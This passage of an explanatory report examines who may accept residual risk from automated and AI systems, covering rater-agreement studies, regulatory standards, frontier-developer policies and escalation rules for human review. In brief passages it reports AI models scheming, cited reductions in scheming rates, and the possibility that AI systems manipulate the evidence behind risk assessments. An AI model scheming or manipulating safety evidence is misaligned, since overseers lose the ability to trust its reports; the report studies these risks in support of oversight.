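A person can add protection without being better than the software, as long as the two miss different hazards. As with the radiologist and the ward doctor, the gain depends on how independent their errors are. If an engineer reads the software's list first and overlooks everything it omits, her review will find nothing new. People are often more confident in human skill with novel hazards than the evidence warrants. Even if that skill is modest, the chance of catching hazards the software misses is a reason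 to keep an independent human search.

### Inconsistent human ratings

The first argument against routine human involvement is that experts often disagree. The engineers in *SAFARI* mostly agreed, but they were checking existing entries. Studies in which raters worked separately have produced very different results.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of an AI system's responses about mental health. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the responses, was 0.269, so about 73 per cent of the variation came from disagreement between raters and measurement error. The experts agreed least on the highest-stakes items. They held different principles about what an AI system should do for people in distress, so carelessness alone does not explain their disagreement.

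In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts audited 75 add-on skills for medical research agents and often disagreed. They gave the same rank to 28 of the skills and differed by more than one rank on 19. Their intraclass correlation was 0.300, though with only two raters the plausible range was 0.08 to 0.49.

Other raters have agreed closely. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters judged the suicide risk in online posts on a four-level scale. Their agreement was between 0.94 and 0.96 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and no two ratings of a post differed by more than one level. However, only 20 posts were rated by all three, and a single rater labelled the other 496 in the collection.

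*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports a similar result for security threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. After practising on two examples, eight people answered 21 narrow questions about a fixed set-up for each threat. The researchers then used a formula to calculate a severity band from each person's answers. The calculated band matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 ratings, or 92.5 per cent.

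Clear scales, practice and a fixed setting may explain the better results, but the four studies differ in too many ways to be sure. None tested engineers rating a machine's hazards or deciding whether to accept a residual risk. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since eight people who answer the same questions and rely on the same formula can all be wrong.

Risk matrices, a common rating tool, can make this worse. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell sets a priority. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues that these grids can introduce errors at every stage of an assessment, and recommends quantitative methods instead. In an invented example, one cell covers a likelihood of 1 to 10 per cent and a loss of £10,000 to £100,000. A risk at the bottom of both ranges has an expected loss of £100, while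 one at the top has an expected loss of £10,000. Two managers who agree on the cell could still treat these risks as equal.

If a hospital asks one expert to approve each case, the result may depend on who is on duty. A fixed rule would remove that variation, but where experts disagree on principle, it would apply one side's principle to every patient. Siddique regards some disagreement between experienced engineers as legitimate and expects five of them to produce five different analyses of the same system. That is a reason to involve several experts when an organisation writes its rule, so that they can debate the principle once and openly.

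### Cost, delay and the financial regulators' doubts

Human review can also cost more than the harm it prevents. The refund agent described earlier had a residual risk of 20 cents a request. If a reviewer paid $30 an hour spent two minutes on each request, the review would cost $1 and could save at most 20 cents. At 1,000 requests a day, reviewing every request would take 33 hours a day, and customers would have to wait for their money. Reviewing only the riskiest request in every 20 would cost an average of 5 cents a request, and would pay for itself if it prevented more than a quarter of the remaining loss.

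*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, supports this kind of "selective human oversight". It reports that continuous manual checking increases cost and mental workload, and that reviewers may interpret acceptable risk differently. It does not specify which cases should go to a person, who should review them or how to resolve disagreements.

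Banks face the problem on a large scale. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants told the Bank of England in February 2026 that human-in-the-loop control was breaking down as AI spread through regulated firms. This complaint alone would be weak evidence, because firms that pay for reviewers have an interest in needing fewer of them.

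Some regulators share the doubt, however. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They thought firms should instead allocate responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they did before they adopted the technology. Another version of the article names Iosco, the international body for securities regulators, in place of the Financial Stability Board.

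These officials still want accountability for software. Their position is close to the reply to the crumple-zone objection, since a senior manager who runs the whole process can change the model, the staffing and the limits, while a clerk who approves one output usually cannot. But the manager, unlike the clerk, may be too far from individual cases to notice when something new goes wrong.

### What practitioners expect

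Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about the use of generative AI in software engineering. The practitioners' organisations included a bank, a telecoms company, government bodies and makers of vehicles and defence systems. Nearly all the practitioners agreed that a human in the loop is the current default. Many expected to move to a human on the loop, but few organisations had done so.

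A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry said that people should follow the usual path of approving the system's actions at the start and stepping back gradually as evidence builds up. The bank's policy requires a person in the loop for every AI system. The interviewee there acknowledged that this slows the bank down, but said it was a deliberate trade for lower risk. An architect in defence said that national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do, but he expected the law to change quickly in a war.

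Bosch and colleagues hypothesised from these interviews that an AI system's authority should match the organisation's testing, data controls, technical containment and human oversight. Too much authority creates danger, while too many controls on a system with little authority create needless delay. By this standard, moving to a human on the loop is justified only when the other protections have improved enough to replace prior approval. But several interviewees said that AI-generated work was growing faster than people's capacity to check it, and that some of their colleagues were losing the skills that checking requires.

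The interviews record what some experienced people expect and do not establish whether the change will be safe. The researchers chose interviewees for variety, but most came from large organisations in Europe and North America, and few worked in legal or compliance departments. The interviews covered software engineering in general, and only part of the discussion concerned accepting residual risk.

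### Responsibility for a decision and for the rule

Much of the disagreement about keeping a human in the loop comes from confusing responsibility for a single decision with responsibility for the rule that produces many decisions. A doctor who decides whether to move one patient up the queue is responsible for that decision, while a manager who lets a program order the queue is responsible for the rule it follows, and so for a year of decisions she will never see.

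The doctor may know that this patient takes a drug that makes bleeding more dangerous, but the manager needs to know how many patients the rule will affect, how often it will be wrong, how bad the worst weekend could be and when the rule stops being valid. The stakes are also larger than any single case suggests. If the refund agent handles 100,000 requests a year, with an average expected loss of 20 cents on each, the person who lets it pay without approval accepts an expected loss of $20,000 a year.

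Accountability and legitimacy are mainly reasons to hold responsible the person or body that sets the rule, because they have the power to change the system and the people affected can challenge them on the values behind it. Bloomfield's argument about understanding applies to whoever accepts the risk. A manager who accepts it through a rule needs to understand the rule and the range of cases it covers, but not every result. Novelty requires someone closer to the work, because whoever sets the rule cannot provide for a danger that nobody has imagined. That person must be able to notice the danger and stop the system.

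The objections about cost and delay are also weaker when the decision is rare and important. A hospital may install a new version of the scan program only four times a year, and each version may affect 5,000 patients. Even if a manager spent a full day reviewing each version, the cost per patient would be very small. A person can reasonably approve each release while the program labels individual scans without prior approval.

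A rule can also outlast the reasons for accepting it. The protocol from Santander's laboratory therefore projects its scores forward. For example, it assumes that regulatory risk rises by 0.05 a year, so a job that scores 0.62 today would reach 0.77 in three years, above the limit of 0.70. The protocol would allow automation now but require a new evaluation then. The assumed increase may be wrong, and the system may change before the new evaluation is due. The underwater-vehicle consultant told Bosch and colleagues about engineers who gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. After the third obstacle it left its course, and an automatic fail-safe had to shut it down.

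## Naming who may accept the residual risk

A person can answer for a residual risk only if they have been given the power to refuse it. Laws, technical standards and company policies assign that power in very different ways. The US military names a rank for each level of risk, US civilian agencies rely on one named official, and the EU's AI Act requires a judgement without specifying who must make it. When a rule doesn't specify who decides, a program's output can more easily replace a person's judgement.

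### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts many of its duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as programs that sort job applications. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires the provider's measures to ensure that the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. It must then control the risks it can't eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system.

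Article 9(5) does not specify who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. The provider is responsible for complying with the Act, and Article 17 requires it to set out the responsibilities of its managers and staff. The provider can therefore assign the decision to a director, a committee or a product manager.

The paragraph doesn't mention automation either. Suppose a supplier decides that its program may wrongly reject at most 1 in 200 qualified applicants. A test pipeline measures a rate of 1 in 250 and records the risk as "acceptable". The supplier could argue that people made the judgement when they chose the limit, and that the pipeline only applied it. This argument is weaker for the overall residual risk, because the supplier must also consider harms such as discrimination and leaks of personal data, which can't be measured in a common unit. The duty doesn't apply yet, so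 no court has had to decide whether such a record would be enough.

The criterion is also open to dispute. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes linking "acceptable residual risk" to proportionality and the ALARP principle. ALARP takes account of cost, but the Act's duty to reduce risk through design refers only to technical feasibility. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed adding a reasonableness test to the judgement of acceptability, but the final wording of Article 9(5) does not include one.

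Article 14 covers human oversight while a high-risk system is in use. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Overseeing a system is different from accepting its residual risk. For example, a recruiter who overrides a screening program's rejection of one applicant has not decided whether the program's error rate is acceptable.

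Both articles concern the high-risk system itself. A tool that drafts the risk file for a recruitment program does not become high-risk merely because it assesses a high-risk system, so Article 14 does not by itself require anyone to oversee the tool. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

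### Medical devices and health software

ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, lets the manufacturer decide whether to accept residual risk. Under the 2019 edition, top management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. A plan for each device records the criteria and assigns responsibilities. Staff compare each residual risk with the criteria. If a risk does not meet them and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may still accept it on evidence that the medical benefits outweigh it.

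The manufacturer must also evaluate the overall residual risk. Suppose an infusion pump has 20 hazards, each with a 1 in 120,000 chance of causing serious injury per use, and the limit for a single hazard is 1 in 100,000. Every hazard passes, but together they could cause serious injury in as many as 1 in 6,000 uses. Software can check each hazard against the limit and add up the risks. To decide whether the pump's benefits justify the total, somebody needs to know how ill the patients are and what other treatments they could have.

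Before the pump goes on sale, the manufacturer must review whether the overall residual risk is acceptable, and the plan should assign this review to people with suitable authority. The standard has no rule about automating the decision. A program's comparison could therefore meet much of the requirement for individual hazards if the manufacturer takes responsibility for it, but it could not replace the final review.

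England has a separate standard, DCB0129, for companies that make health software. The 2018 text requires the company to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be an experienced clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management. The officer makes sure the company follows its clinical risk process. The company keeps a hazard log and sets out its argument and evidence in a clinical safety case report.

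A language model could draft the log or the report, and DCB0129 has no specific rule about this. But a model cannot hold a clinician's registration, so it cannot be the officer. The officer's power may also be limited. She might conclude that the scan program needs the extra check while the company's finance director controls the money to build it.

A companion standard, DCB0160, puts similar duties on the health organisation that uses the software. If hospitals A and B were in England, each would need its own clinical safety officer, who could take into account the catch rate of that hospital's staff.

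### Ranks and risk levels in the US military

The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, combines the severity and probability of each hazard into a risk level. According to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), the standard leaves the choice of who accepts the risk to a separate series of instructions. One of these, the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), assigns the decision as follows:

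| Risk level | Who may accept it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The chief acquisition official of the military service or agency, or of the whole department | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of projects | Yes |
| Medium or low | The program manager, who runs the project | No |

The lead systems engineer must document the acceptance before the project exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. A test that puts soldiers near a prototype may therefore need an acceptance long before the system enters service. An acceptance covers one configuration in one setting, so a later test under riskier conditions may need another. AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, a defence procurement guide, quotes the standard's rule for systems already in service. If accident reports or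 user feedback show that a risk is higher or lower than believed, somebody must accept the revised risk.

The instruction requires the holders of particular posts to accept the risk, so a tool's output can't meet the requirement, but it can affect which official receives the case. Suppose a driverless supply vehicle could run over and kill a soldier. Under the example probability bands in MIL-STD-882E, the risk is high if the chance of this happening over the vehicle's life is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and serious if it is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. If the estimate is 1 in 800, the decision goes to the chief acquisition official, but if it is 1 in 1,200, the decision goes one level lower. These estimates differ by a factor of 1.5, well below the factor of three in HSE's warning about uncertain inputs.

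Splitting one hazard into several can have the same effect. If a team divided the 1 in 800 hazard into collisions while driving forwards and collisions while reversing, each with a chance of 1 in 1,600, both would count as serious and neither would need the most senior official's acceptance. A language model that writes very detailed hazard lists could split hazards this way without anyone intending it.

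Risks that a program manager may accept individually can also add up to one that would need a more senior official's approval. Suppose a project has 30 independent hazards, each with a 0.09 per cent chance of leaving a soldier with a permanent partial disability. Each is a medium risk, so the program manager may accept all 30. The chance that at least one of these accidents happens is about 2.7 per cent, and a single hazard with that probability and severity would be a high risk. The program manager must report the status of the risks at technical reviews, but the instruction does not require a more senior official to accept the total. ISO 14971 and the AI Act both require a judgement of overall residual risk, which would deal with this problem if the people making the judgement had enough authority.

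MIL-STD-882E also has a rule for missing evidence. If a team has not finished the checks required for the most critical software, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk. An organisation could apply the same rule to automated assessments, so that a result of "unknown" goes to a more senior person instead of being treated as a low risk.

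These rules could change. USD(R&amp;E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, lists a working group set up in 2021 to update the standard.

### The authorising official in US government

US civilian agencies follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The second revision of its SP 800-37, published in 2018, describes how an agency decides whether to operate an information system. The decision belongs to an authorising official, a senior government official who takes responsibility for the security and privacy risks of running the system.

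Before deciding, the official receives a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports and a schedule for fixing known weaknesses. For example, assessors might find that a benefits system keeps employees' accounts open for a week after they leave. The official could refuse permission to operate the system, or allow it for a limited time on condition that the agency closes the accounts within a day.

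SP 800-37 is stricter about delegation than the other standards described here. The authorising official's representative may prepare the package, talk to the assessors and do most of the official's other work, but may not make or sign the authorisation decision. Since the official cannot delegate the acceptance of risk to a colleague, it would be hard to argue that she could delegate it to a program.

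NIST nevertheless encourages agencies to automate the work that supports the decision. Tools can assemble the package and collect new evidence while the system is running, so the official can review the risk continuously instead of waiting for a fixed renewal date. FedRAMP likewise automates checks but leaves each agency to decide whether to use the cloud service.

A personal signature does not guarantee careful thought. An official who had to renew the permissions for 200 systems every year would decide nearly one case every working day. She would probably rely on a summary, and whoever wrote it, whether a person or a language model, would strongly influence her decision.

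### What frontier AI developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from the company's AI models. Under the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each type of threat, the report analyses the risk left after the company's safeguards. Anthropic must also explain in the report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why.

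The company's specialists draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any resulting plans for development or deployment may go ahead. Afterwards they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors.

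The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if a major role in the decision to proceed is played by "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a company's own models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' models create anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten companies' models together create a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and withdrawing any one company's model would lower the chance by 1 in 10,000. A company might consider the total risk intolerable and still go ahead because its own contribution is small. If all ten reasoned this way, the full risk would remain even though no company had accepted it.

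Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development. GovAI, a research organisation, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports at least let the company signal that it considers the industry's total risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

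Extra approval therefore depends on the type of argument rather than on the size of the risk. If the chief executive and the officer judged that a model's benefits alone justified a very high risk, the procedure would not require the board's approval. The policy also does not define a "major role". The officer is responsible for judgement calls about what the policy means, so one of the two people making the original decision may also help determine whether the board has to approve it.

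Not every release comes with a Risk Report. Between reports, the officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, and the company publishes a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model. If the company starts using certain powerful models internally between reports, the next report must discuss how it made those decisions and whether they still appear reasonable. Some decisions to accept risk may therefore get their fullest written review only after the company has started using the model.

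The policy treats automation mainly as a possible problem with evidence. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic warns that once AI can automate much of AI research, it may also produce much of the analysis behind risk assessments. Anthropic recommends that developers then consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. The policy assigns the final decision to two people and does not provide for a model to make it.

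The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the final decision, expressly including whether to accept residual risk, to the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. An internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The board can reverse the final decision. The chief executive can therefore delegate the decision to another person, but the framework does not provide for delegating it to software.

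The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was less specific. It required an appropriate corporate governance function to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that had reached certain dangerous capability levels. It did not identify the people who would make that decision, so an outsider reading it could not tell whom to hold responsible for a bad one.

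All three frameworks are company policies, which the companies can rewrite. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust's powers have grown since the rewrite of February 2026. An April update allowed it to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, version history).

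### The missing risk owner in AI safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for frontier AI with those in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In those industries, developers must document everything they did about a residual risk, and a risk owner decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. In frontier AI, Feakins and colleagues find this decision only "implicit" in safety documents, the system cards that companies publish about their models, and some model releases.

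In one of their examples, a company trains its model on human feedback to refuse requests for help making chemical or biological weapons, but this training may also make the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. A risk owner would have to decide explicitly whether to accept the extra sycophancy. Without a risk owner, the team working on weapons refusals might report a success while no one took responsibility for the side effect.

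Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, in which a training method reduced scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Scheming here means that a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The remaining scheming may be part of the residual risk that a developer accepts, but a published percentage does not show who accepted it or why that level was tolerable.

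The risk also needs an owner before release. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for focusing on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, when earlier choices also affect the risk. For example, a company might choose a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to read. If the risk owner first learns of this choice after training, she can only refuse the release at great expense or accept a risk that somebody else chose.

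The Nimrod disaster shows that a safety case can exist without anyone properly dealing with its risks. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry, which Feakins and colleagues cite, found that the aircraft's safety case had left many hazards open or unclassified. People had largely used the document to confirm that an old aircraft was safe. A named risk owner might not have prevented the fire, but would have had a clear duty to ask why so many entries were unfinished.

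The critique fits research papers on AI safety cases better than it fits some company policies. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Feakins and colleagues cite, already had a Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI's 2025 framework names the person who accepts residual risk. Their list of 13 papers and policies is meant to be illustrative, so it can't show how common the problem is. However, these company frameworks assign responsibility for a whole report or release, not for each risk, so a side effect such as sycophancy could still have no owner.

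The critique's use of ALARP is less convincing. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity of that harm would seem infinite. They suggest that ALARP's test of gross disproportion eases the problem. But if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability has infinite value, so no cost could be disproportionate. The owner would have to put a finite value on the harm or use a different criterion, such as a maximum probability, and either choice would need someone with the authority to make it.

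### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Who decides | What they must consider | Delegation | Could a tool's output be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9(5) | The provider; no named person | Residual risk of each hazard and overall | The provider can assign the task | Not addressed |
| ISO 14971 | The manufacturer | The criteria, each residual risk, the overall risk and the benefits | The plan assigns responsibilities | Possibly for single hazards, but not for the final review |
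| DCB0129 | The manufacturer, with a clinical safety officer | The hazard log and safety case report | The officer must be a registered clinician | Not addressed, but a tool cannot be the officer |
| Department of Defense | An official whose rank depends on the risk | The documented risk, plus the users' agreement if it is serious or high | No provision for a lower rank | No |
| NIST SP 800-37 | The authorising official | The authorisation package | Not for the decision or signature | No |
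| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the trust | The Risk Report and feedback on it | No provision | No |
| OpenAI (2025) | The chief executive or a designated person | The advisory group's recommendation | Yes, to a person | No |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | An unnamed governance function | The safety case | Not specified | Not addressed |

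An organisation writing its own rule has to choose whether one person or a group accepts the residual risk. With a single decision-maker, such as NIST's authorising official, everyone knows whom to ask for an explanation. A committee can bring together a clinician, an engineer and a lawyer, but each may assume that another has checked the difficult part. Under OpenAI's 2025 arrangement, a group advises and one person decides, which keeps responsibility clear if the company also records any advice that person rejected. Anthropic names two people, but its policy does not explain what happens if they disagree. The chief executive is likely to have more power within the company than the officer.

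Independence from the product team is harder to arrange. A military program manager has to deliver a system on time and within budget, yet may accept its medium and low risks. Someone further from the project decides whether to accept serious and high risks, and the users' representative must agree. This gives some influence to the soldiers who will operate the system, but not to civilians who may live near it. ISO 14971 and DCB0129 do not give patients a comparable veto. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer both work for the company that profits from the model, so approval by the trust or an external review would add more independence than a second employee's signature.

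The third choice is whether to match authority to the size of the risk. This lets senior people spend their time on the decisions that most need it. Hospital B could let its radiology manager accept risks of short delays, but leave decisions about risks of serious injury to the medical director and risks of several deaths to the board. The hospital would also need a rule for the total risk.

If software calculates the risk level, somebody senior should approve the method and the boundaries between levels. Otherwise, the radiology manager could change a setting in the tool and give herself authority over a risk that the hospital meant for its medical director. The hospital could also send a case to the more senior person whenever the upper bound of the risk estimate crosses a boundary, even if the best estimate does not.

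## Organising the human review

After naming a risk owner, an organisation must decide which automated findings people will check, and how closely. Suppose the company that makes the hospital scan program runs an assurance tool that produces 1,000 findings a month. For each finding, the tool describes a hazard, rates it, and assesses whether the residual risk is within the limit. The company has 80 hours of reviewers' time a month, enough for 160 careful reviews of 30 minutes each. These figures are invented, but several practitioners described the same kind of shortage to Bosch and colleagues.

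### Signing off every finding

If a person signed off every finding, 1,000 findings would take 500 hours a month, more than six times the 80 hours available. Fitting them all into 80 hours would leave reviewers less than five minutes for each, which is enough time to check that somebody has filled in the form but not to read the test report behind it.

Having a person sign off everything suits decisions that are few and serious, such as whether to release each of the scan program's four new versions a year. It also suits the first months of a new tool, when nobody knows which of its findings are usually right. The results from those months can show where the company could safely check less.

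Review can cost more than the automation it controls. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate for a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the agent's variable running costs, and the language model's usage charges made up 20 to 25 per cent. At those proportions, halving review would cut variable costs by about 36 per cent, while halving the usage charges would cut them by about 11 per cent. These savings explain why firms want to review less, but the estimate does not measure what they would lose by doing so. It also covers only one kind of agent and comes second-hand from an executive at a software supplier.

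Pan suggests asking whether a checkpoint catches serious problems and changes what the agent does, or only adds delay. He accepts that a firm may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

### When a finding must go to a person

An escalation rule states when an automated finding must go to a person. Its main triggers are severity, irreversibility, novelty and uncertainty.

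Severity is the simplest criterion to apply. If a mistake could kill or seriously injure a patient, a person reviews the finding regardless of the tool's confidence.

Irreversibility needs its own trigger for human review because a later check cannot repair some mistakes. If the scan program wrongly labels a scan "routine" in the morning, a radiologist who reads it that afternoon can still correct the label, but nobody can recover the scan if a program deletes the only copy. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists payments, outgoing messages and permanent deletions among the irreversible actions that may need human approval.

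One of the framework's case studies shows how a company can combine severity and irreversibility. Dayos, which sells automation software, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
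| 60% | Password resets, requests for access | The agent, with an audit of a selection every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Security changes, release of new software | People only |

Dayos counts everything in the first tier as fully reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. An administrator can withdraw access granted to the wrong person, but that person may already have read a confidential file. The case study also gives no error rate for any tier, so it illustrates a way of sorting requests but is not evidence that the sorting is safe.

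The novelty trigger covers cases unlike those in the tool's record. For the scan program, these might include scans from a new model of scanner or the first scans of children. IMDA gives the example of an agent that chooses a delivery route twice as long as the median. A small change can also make a familiar action new. An engineer using CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, can give standing approval to a command that fetches a web page. If a later version of the command also writes a file, CodeBuddy can prompt the engineer for approval again.

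No trigger covers every new danger, so a nurse who notices that a warning is hidden on a screen also needs a way to start a review.

The triggers work best when any one of them is enough to require human review. If the company combined them into a weighted score, a very low uncertainty score could cancel out a high severity score, and nobody would review a possibly fatal hazard. IMDA also advises organisations to enforce approvals through the system's own controls where possible. An instruction in the model's prompt is weaker, because people may bypass it or the model may stop following it.

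### Why the tool's own confidence is a weak trigger

Many tools attach a confidence score to each finding, but sending people only the findings with low scores could miss errors that received high ones. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide by staff at the consultancy Thoughtworks, that invented answers can look authoritative and that standard monitoring records them as successful responses. They write as practitioners and give no measured error rate.

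Even accurate confidence scores do not show which findings are wrong. Suppose a tool gives each of 860 findings a confidence of 98 per cent, and 17 of them are wrong. The scores are accurate, but a reviewer who sees only the scores cannot pick out the 17.

Confidence also leaves out the consequences of a mistake. Suppose the tool is 99 per cent sure of a finding that would cost $1 million if it were wrong, and 70 per cent sure of one that would cost $1,000. The expected loss is $10,000 for the first and $300 for the second, but a rule based on confidence alone would send a reviewer the second finding. A hazard that the tool never listed has no confidence score.

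The company can measure uncertainty in other ways. It could run two different models and escalate the findings on which they disagree, as Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest. It could also escalate any finding that lacks a source or concerns conditions outside the tests. These signals can still fail when both models make the same mistake, so the company also needs to check some of the findings it does not escalate.

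### Fitting the rules to the reviewers' time

In 80 hours, the company's reviewers can check 160 findings. Suppose that in a typical month 120 findings are uncertain and 60 are severe, and that 40 of these are both. To keep the example short, the severe group includes anything irreversible and the uncertain group includes anything new. The number that must go to a person is:

120 + 60 − 40 = 140

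That leaves time for 20 more, which the company draws at random from the other 860.

| Type of finding | Findings a month | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain but not severe | 80 | 80 |
| Severe but not uncertain | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |
| Neither | 860 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 |

A rule based only on uncertainty would have missed 20 severe findings a month.

The random sample is the only check on findings that look safe. If 2 per cent of the 860 are wrong, and reviewers recognise a wrong finding when they see one, the chance that a month's sample contains at least one is:

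1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Over six months the company samples 120 findings, and the chance rises to:

1 − 0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 91%

By then, about 103 wrong findings would have passed through the low-risk group, and the samples would have contained between two and three of them on average. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch individual errors. If 10 per cent of the 140 mandatory findings were wrong, reviewers would find 14 errors in 70 hours, or one every five hours, compared with one every 25 hours in the random sample. The company still needs the sample because it has no other evidence about the 840 findings that nobody reads.

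A clean sample is easy to overrate. If the reviewers find nothing wrong in one month's 20 findings, the upper bound on the error rate is still about 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. After six such months, it falls to about 2.5 per cent.

Reviewers should not choose the sample themselves, because they might pick quick or interesting cases. Nobody should know in advance which findings it will include. When the sample reveals an error, the company should correct that finding, check every other finding for the same mistake, and add a trigger for similar cases. If the tool had used a weekday catch rate for weekend scans, for example, the company should add a trigger for weekend data.

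Reviewers may sometimes not have time for all the mandatory cases. A new version of the scan program might raise the number of uncertain findings from 120 to 170 a month while the other figures stay the same. The reviewers would have 190 mandatory cases a month, 30 more than they can handle, and no time for the sample. If this continued for six months, the backlog would reach 180 cases, more than a month's work.

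The company could pay for another 15 hours a month, or delay the release until reviewers have caught up. It could also lower the threshold for calling a finding "certain", which would clear the queue without making any finding more reliable. Someone who isn't responsible for meeting the release date should therefore approve any change to the triggers. IMDA suggests denying an action by default when no supervisor is available or no approval rule covers it. That default suits a software release, which can wait, better than a scan program already in use.

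### Watching a system while it runs

Keeping a person on the loop suits frequent, reversible actions, provided someone can notice a problem and stop the system before it does much harm. If the refund agent's supervisor took 30 minutes to notice a fault and stop it, the agent would process about 21 of its 1,000 daily requests in the meantime. Even if each one led to a wrong refund of $200, the loss would be about $4,200.

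The same half-hour can be ruinous in a faster system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute. At that speed, a program must stop the system, and people can only choose the stopping rule beforehand and decide when to restart.

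People also need to watch the right measurements. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* explains that a model's performance may fall when its input data change, even though processor and memory readings stay normal. A supervisor who sees only those readings would not notice that a scan program had begun to miss haemorrhages.

The same review of 44 studies concludes that existing tools rarely connect signals from a running system to the people accountable for it. It also finds that few of the studies tested their tools in realistic conditions. An alert does little good if it goes to a shared mailbox. For each alert, the organisation needs to specify who receives it, how quickly they must respond and what they may switch off without asking permission.

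### What the reviewer must see and state

A reviewer who decides whether to accept a residual risk needs more than a rating and a button. For the scan program, an invented record might contain:

- **Evidence:** the program missed 3 urgent findings in 15,000 test scans, and all three were small bleeds.
- **Assumption:** radiologists read every scan on the same day.
- **Unresolved defeater:** nobody has tested the program on images from the hospital's new scanner.
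- **Reason for acceptance:** only 3 per cent of scans come from that scanner, and a radiologist will read those first until the tests are complete.

The company's tool could draft the first three entries, but the person who accepts the risk should supply the reason. A written reason, unlike a ticked box, lets a later reviewer see that the acceptance no longer holds if the new scanner starts to produce half the images.

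Financial institutions have begun to plan such records for AI agents. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* describes SAFR, an industry framework that sets out how to bring in human oversight and what to record at every decision. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, published the framework in July 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the framework is not regulatory guidance, so firms need not follow it.

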